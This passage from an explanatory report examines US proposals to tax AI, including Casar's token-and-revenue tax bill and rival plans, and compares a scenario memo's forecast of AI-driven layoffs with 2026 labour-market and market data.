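A compute tax is a tax on computing power. The government could charge data-centre operators for their chips, electricity or the number of calculations they perform. Operators would try to pass the cost on to AI companies, which would raise their prices. Korinek told the Journal in May that people had discussed the idea only in "very select circles" six months earlier, but that it had since become much more mainstream.

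Physical equipment is easier to count than tokens, but the amount of computing needed for a task keeps changing. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model improved so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens with half as many calculations. It could replace just as much human work, but the compute tax on that work would fall by half. They argue that a token tax would stay the same. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but they propose a percentage of the price. If the price of AI fell by 30% a year, as Chen assumes, a 10% tax on a task priced at $100 today would raise $10 now and about $1.70 in five years.

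Gordon and Patel note that a tax on the computing power used to train models would discourage improving them. People who fear the layoff spiral might consider this a benefit, because the memo's layoffs continue only as long as AI keeps improving. But Yale economist Pascual Restrepo told the Journal that a tax on computing would also slow drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. He warned that a heavy tax could push American AI development overseas, where it could still replace American workers.

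Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that nobody knows enough about AI's future effects to redesign the tax system now. If wages did lose their central place in the economy, it says, more moderate options would include extending sales taxes to AI services for final users or changing corporate taxes. The uncertainty is a stronger objection to a large permanent tax than to one that stays small unless unemployment rises.

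### Casar's bill

Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, have proposed a tax that works this way. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the official record, shows that Casar introduced the bill on 6 August. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking service's summary, an AI company would owe the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process
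- 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies

Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, counting people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. A company with $8 billion of AI revenue that processed $10 billion worth of tokens would owe $240 million, based on its revenue. If it gave away more of its services and earned only $5 billion, it would owe $200 million, based on its tokens. The token calculation stops a company from avoiding the tax by offering AI free or using it internally.

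The tax does not require AI companies to make a profit, so it could raise money soon after layoffs began. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), a company that runs an open-weight model itself would also owe the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. Tax officials would have to decide why a company's payroll had fallen, which would also be a difficulty with a displacement tax.

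The opening rates are too low to affect many layoffs. If the AI supplier passed on the full 3%, the company in the memo's example would pay $600,000 more a year, but only $450,000 of that would result from automating. The $450,000 is about a fifth of the $2.3 million the company would save on its share of payroll taxes. Casar has described slower adoption by big companies as "a feature as much as a bug", but slowing adoption would require much higher rates. The increase during periods of high unemployment could be enough if it were steep, and it would make AI more expensive just when struggling companies in the memo are buying more of it.

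All the tax revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund full-time jobs in areas such as childcare, housing and infrastructure, along with some training. Each $100 billion of AI revenue would provide $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. At that rate, employing the 4 million people in Shah's scenario would cost $240 billion a year. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues that the tax will raise little if AI does not replace millions of workers, but will provide money if it does. The tax is designed to work that way, but 3% would cover only a small part of the cost of employing everyone who needed a job.

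### Other proposals in Washington

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes several alternatives to Casar's bill. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) adds a draft by Senator Brian Schatz, and *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (Axios, 2026) covers a plan by a candidate for Congress.

| Proposed by | Tax | Use of the money | Latest reported status |
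|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs | Introduced in August, no vote by late August |
| Elizabeth Warren | Tax on AI companies, based partly on data centres' energy use | Investment in workers | Public call, September |
| Ron Wyden | New excise tax, with fewer tax breaks for data centres | Affected workers and communities | Proposed by August |
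| Brian Schatz | Excise tax on AI companies' revenue | Help for states and cities to hire displaced workers | Draft, March |
| Alex Bores | Token tax, public stakes in AI companies and tax-code changes | Payments to citizens if AI displaces many workers | Campaign plan, April |
| Dario Amodei | 3% of revenue from the use of AI models | Redistribution | Suggestion, no bill |

*Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026) listed Warren among the progressives floating such plans in June. Energy is a practical basis for a tax because electricity meters already measure it. The tax would encourage companies to buy more efficient chips, but a chip that did twice as much work with the same electricity would also halve the tax on each task. If data centres used some of their power for other services, such as video streaming, the law would have to separate that use from AI.

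Schatz's tax would be "non-deductible", so it would cost companies more than an ordinary excise tax at the same rate. A profitable company can normally subtract a $4 million excise tax from its taxable profit, saving $840,000 in corporate tax. Under Schatz's draft, the company would bear the full $4 million.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called his 3% tax a "reasonable solution to the problem", although he said it was against his economic interest. Casar's bill would tax revenue at the same rate, but that does not mean Amodei endorses the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would accept a 10% tax on its token use.

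Ramzanali, who has publicly supported Casar's jobs programme, cites a poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states favoured new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Casar's bill had only three cosponsors by late August, all Democrats. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

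## The memo's dated events set against 2026

Most of the memo's crisis happens in 2027 and 2028, but Citrini Research also put several dated figures in 2026:

| | The memo | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | Near 8,000 in October | About 7,540 at the end of October, 7,302 on 4 December |
| Nasdaq | Above 30,000 in October | Nasdaq-100 about 28,100 in early November, Nasdaq composite 24,800 on 1 December |
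| Job openings | Below 5.5 million in October | 7.7 million in October |
| Unemployed people per opening | About 1.7 | About 0.9 |
| Office-job openings | Falling sharply in November and December | Rising in October |
| Ten-year government bond yield | Starting to fall from 4.3% in October | 5.08% on 2 December |
| Output per hour | Growing at its fastest since the 1950s | Up 2.1% in the year to the third quarter |
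| Real wages | Falling for most of the year | Hourly pay up 3.0% in the year to November, prices up about 3.7% |

The memo came closest on share prices and wages. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,910 on the Friday before publication, so reaching 8,000 required a 16% rise. 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) showed it at about 7,694 in early November, up 11%. The gain had shrunk to 6% by 4 December, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 1.4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Tech Retreat* (2026). The memo doesn't specify which Nasdaq index it means, but the Nasdaq-100 was about 6% short of 30,000 in early November.

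### Job openings

ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) called the American labour market steady. October's openings were the highest since May 2024.

The memo's figure for the fall in job openings is wrong. Citrini Research describes 5.5 million openings as a 15% fall in a year, which implies about 6.5 million in October 2025. But the first official estimate for that month, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025), was 7.7 million, which would make the fall 29%. The Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), published seventeen days before the memo, put openings in December 2025 at 6.5 million. Van Geelen and Shah probably took 15% off that number because it was the latest they had.

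With 5.5 million openings, the memo's ratio of 1.7 unemployed people to each opening also implies that about 9.4 million people, or 5.5% of the labour force, would be out of work. Yet its narrator says the headline rate "did not blow out". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the actual October figures as 7.1 million people and 4.1%.

Job openings grew most in office work in October. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, reported 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance than in September, and 108,000 more in professional and business services. Total openings rose by only 214,000, so openings elsewhere fell by about 56,000. The memo describes the reverse, with office openings collapsing while those in construction, healthcare and the trades hold up. However, this is only one month's change, and employers hired at the same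 rate as in September even though openings rose.

Professional and business services added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026, although this category includes cleaners and security guards as well as consultants. Unemployment among people with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.6%. The information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and phone companies, fits the memo better because it lost 33,000 jobs from August to October.

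In the memo's scenario, growth in the software company ServiceNow's new contract value slows from 23% to 14% in the third quarter of 2026, and its shares fall 18%. The narrator blames layoffs at its large clients. If many of the biggest American employers had cut 15% of their staff, layoffs would probably have risen nationally, but Irwin put the layoff rate at 1% a month, near its historic low. National figures don't measure ServiceNow's contract sales, however, and clients could have bargained for lower prices without laying anybody off.

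### What a 4% unemployment rate can hide

Unemployment fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% a year later, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles the official data. That fall alone is weaker evidence against the memo than it looks, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that the labour force had shrunk by 1 million in a year, including 178,000 in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

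The November figure is too small to mean much by itself, because the official survey of employers can reliably detect only monthly changes of about 122,000 jobs or more. But hiring was slow all year, averaging 71,000 new jobs a month, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that even 47,000 a month, the average for the latest three months, was enough to keep unemployment from rising, because net immigration was close to zero.

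If AI had pushed many people out of the labour force, the number who wanted a job but had stopped looking should have grown. It changed little in October, at 6.0 million. Only 448,000 of them had stopped because they believed there was no work for them. Adding these discouraged workers to the official count gives an unemployment rate of about 4.4%, below the 5% at which the tax in Casar's bill would start to rise.

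The memo's product manager would be harder to find in the jobs data. As a self-employed Uber driver, she would count as employed in the government's survey of households and would not appear in its survey of employers. Many professionals could therefore move into worse jobs without raising unemployment. One sign would be more people working part-time because they couldn't get full-time work. That number rose by 339,000 in October, to 4.8 million. Almost all of the rise came from people whose employers had less work for them, which could mean weak sales, AI or ordinary monthly noise.

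Economists disagreed about November's figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called them "awesomely strong", since nearly everybody who wanted a job had one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called them "shockingly weak" and said the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Hiring and layoff rates were both low, as Long said, but that is a different problem from the layoff spiral, which starts with mass dismissals.

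### Young workers and layoffs blamed on AI

Slow hiring most hurts people looking for their first job, and the clearest signs of AI's effect on employment are among the young. In August, Erik Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers. In October, the Banque de France reported that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others, though total headcount had not noticeably fallen.

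A Statistics Canada study in November, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed ones. A weak economy could explain both declines, but not why exposed jobs did worse in the American and French studies. Another possible explanation for that gap is that exposed industries hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back.

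Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, it would not do much to start the memo's slump. The scenario depends on people who earn $180,000 and spend accordingly. A graduate who expected a $60,000 job but has to take one that pays $35,000 would spend $22,500 less, assuming she spends 90 cents of each dollar, compared with $81,000 less for the product manager. The loss could still grow over time if companies never train the people who would later have become senior staff.

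Layoffs that employers attribute to AI are an unreliable measure of AI's effect on employment. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more modern, and the company less troubled, than blaming poor sales would. Investors rewarded Block when its chief executive credited AI tools for February's job cuts, which gave other companies a reason to use the same explanation. The measure can also miss real effects, because a company that uses AI to avoid replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.8 million people in an ordinary month, so a month with 50,000 layoffs blamed on AI would add less than 3% to the total even if none of them would have happened otherwise.

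### Looking for ghost GDP in the figures

2026 resembled the memo most closely on pay. Hourly wages grew 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose about 3.7%, so an hour's work bought less than it had a year earlier. Expensive oil was part of the reason, but wage growth had also slowed from 3.9% a year earlier, a rate that would have kept pay slightly ahead of prices. Long noted that wage growth was the lowest in more than five years, which is odd when unemployment is only 4%. Workers who fear that AI could replace them may be asking for less, but the figures don't show why wage growth slowed.

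Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the summer, faster than usual, while unit labour costs (what companies pay workers for each unit of output) fell 0.7%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the increase over a full year was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the long-run American average and far below the boom in the scenario.

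These numbers allow a rough estimate of ghost GDP as Xupeng Chen defines it, the growth of output minus the growth of labour income. Hours worked in private companies rose 1.3% in the year to October, so their real output grew by about 3.4%. Total weekly pay rose 4.5% in dollars. To compare the two, output must also be in dollars, which means adding the rise in companies' prices:

ghost GDP = 2.1% + 1.3% + price growth − 4.5%

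If companies' prices rose 2.5%, ghost GDP was 1.4 percentage points. If they rose as fast as consumer prices, it was 2.6 points. The memo's fall in the labour share implies about 5 points a year, while the slow decline of the previous half-century implies about 0.3. Ghost GDP was therefore probably well above normal in 2026, but about half or less of what the scenario requires. That would lower a labour share of 56% by roughly 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 points a year in the memo.

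This estimate leaves out benefits such as health insurance, and the dates of the figures do not match exactly. It also does not identify the cause. When oil prices rise, energy companies' profits can grow faster than wages even if nobody uses AI.

More importantly, there is little sign of the other half of the memo's argument, a fall in workers' buying power and spending. Total pay rose slightly faster than prices because people worked more hours, so workers as a group could buy a little more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end higher last day of November as tech leads rebound* (2026) reported record online sales of $13.1 billion on Black Friday, up 11.1% from a year earlier, though some of that rise came from higher prices and online shopping is only part of household spending. However, hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses cut 31,000 jobs in November. Households often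 cut back there first, so several more months of such losses would be a better warning of weaker spending than the national payroll total.

### War, oil and interest rates

Van Geelen and Shah did not foresee the war with Iran, which began six days after they published. The war was still raising oil prices in early December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that attacks on ships in the Strait of Hormuz had pushed oil up almost 5% in a day, with Brent crude, the international benchmark, near $95 a barrel.

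This helps explain why bond yields rose, while in the memo they fell. The ten-year yield was 4.03% on the day after the memo and 5.08% on 2 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Traders were worried about inflation rather than a collapse in spending, and were almost certain that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate the following week.

High inflation would also make the memo's slump harder to fight. The Fed had room to cut its rate from 3.75-4%, but cutting while prices were rising by 3.7% a year would risk making inflation worse. Fornaro and Wolf's remedy for automation already requires some extra inflation, and expensive oil makes the public less willing to tolerate it before AI has displaced anyone.

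### The November fall in AI shares

In the memo, the market falls in November 2027, after a recession and a wave of defaults. Shares in AI companies fell in November 2026, but for nearly the opposite reason. The S&P 500 lost about 2.6% that month, which was one of the most volatile in more than a year. Shares in chipmakers and other AI companies recovered some of their losses at the end of November, then fell again. On 4 December the Nasdaq composite dropped 2.3% and the Dow only 0.7%, which suggests that investors were moving out of AI shares more than out of stocks in general.

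In the memo, AI suppliers keep thriving while the companies and households around them get poorer. But in late 2026 investors doubted the suppliers. Citrini had explained why in its November review of its investment themes. It traced the year's boom to April, when the war had pushed share prices down and demand for AI coding tools was exploding. Three months of euphoria followed, until "buyers ran out".

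By then the largest cloud companies were spending at a rate of almost $1 trillion a year, more than the $600-800 billion in the memo, but AI revenue was far behind. Citrini concluded that the bigger risk for AI shares was now a fall. Either revenue would have to grow about tenfold or the companies would have to spend less, and Citrini expected a bit of both. In Wallstreetcn's *“芯片网红”Citrini：AI狂潮靠借钱，市场一慌就可能断粮*, van Geelen said that big technology companies had once paid for data centres from their own profits, but that the industry now relied heavily on lenders and new shareholders, who might stop providing money if revenue disappointed.

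The memo described a scenario in which AI succeeds so well that it harms the economy. Nine months later, its publisher worried mainly that AI would earn too little to justify its cost. Cutting data-centre spending by a fifth would remove about $200 billion of demand, or 0.7% of a $30 trillion economy, before adjusting for imported chips. That could cause a downturn without a layoff spiral. The two dangers can also occur together, since an AI model might replace a $180,000 employee for $200 a month and bring its maker little revenue.

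Citrini has also become less gloomy about at least some software companies. It added a theme called "Boomer Software: SaaS Survivors" to its November portfolio. SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent by subscription. The name suggests the firm expects some older suppliers to survive the threat the memo described.

Events in 2026 matched the critics' expectations more closely than the memo's timetable. Unemployment has fallen since Frank Flight of Citadel Securities cited it in his February rebuttal. But van Geelen thought his own scenario was unlikely and its timetable too fast, so a year without mass layoffs is about as consistent with his forecast as with Flight's.

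### The next dates to check

The events dated 2027 and 2028 cannot be tested yet, though some are close. The first is the ten-year yield's fall to 3.2% by about February 2027, which would require a drop of almost 1.9 percentage points in under three months. Real GDP would have to start shrinking in the first quarter of 2027 for a recession to match the memo's timing.

Two events in April would test the memo's claims about particular industries. In the memo, Moody's downgrades $18 billion of debt at 14 software companies owned by private equity firms, and Mastercard reports that growth in card purchases has slowed from 5.9% to 3.4%. Either could happen without a recession. The Mastercard slowdown would support the memo's argument about middlemen only if shoppers' AI agents were avoiding cards, because card purchases would also slow if households were short of money.
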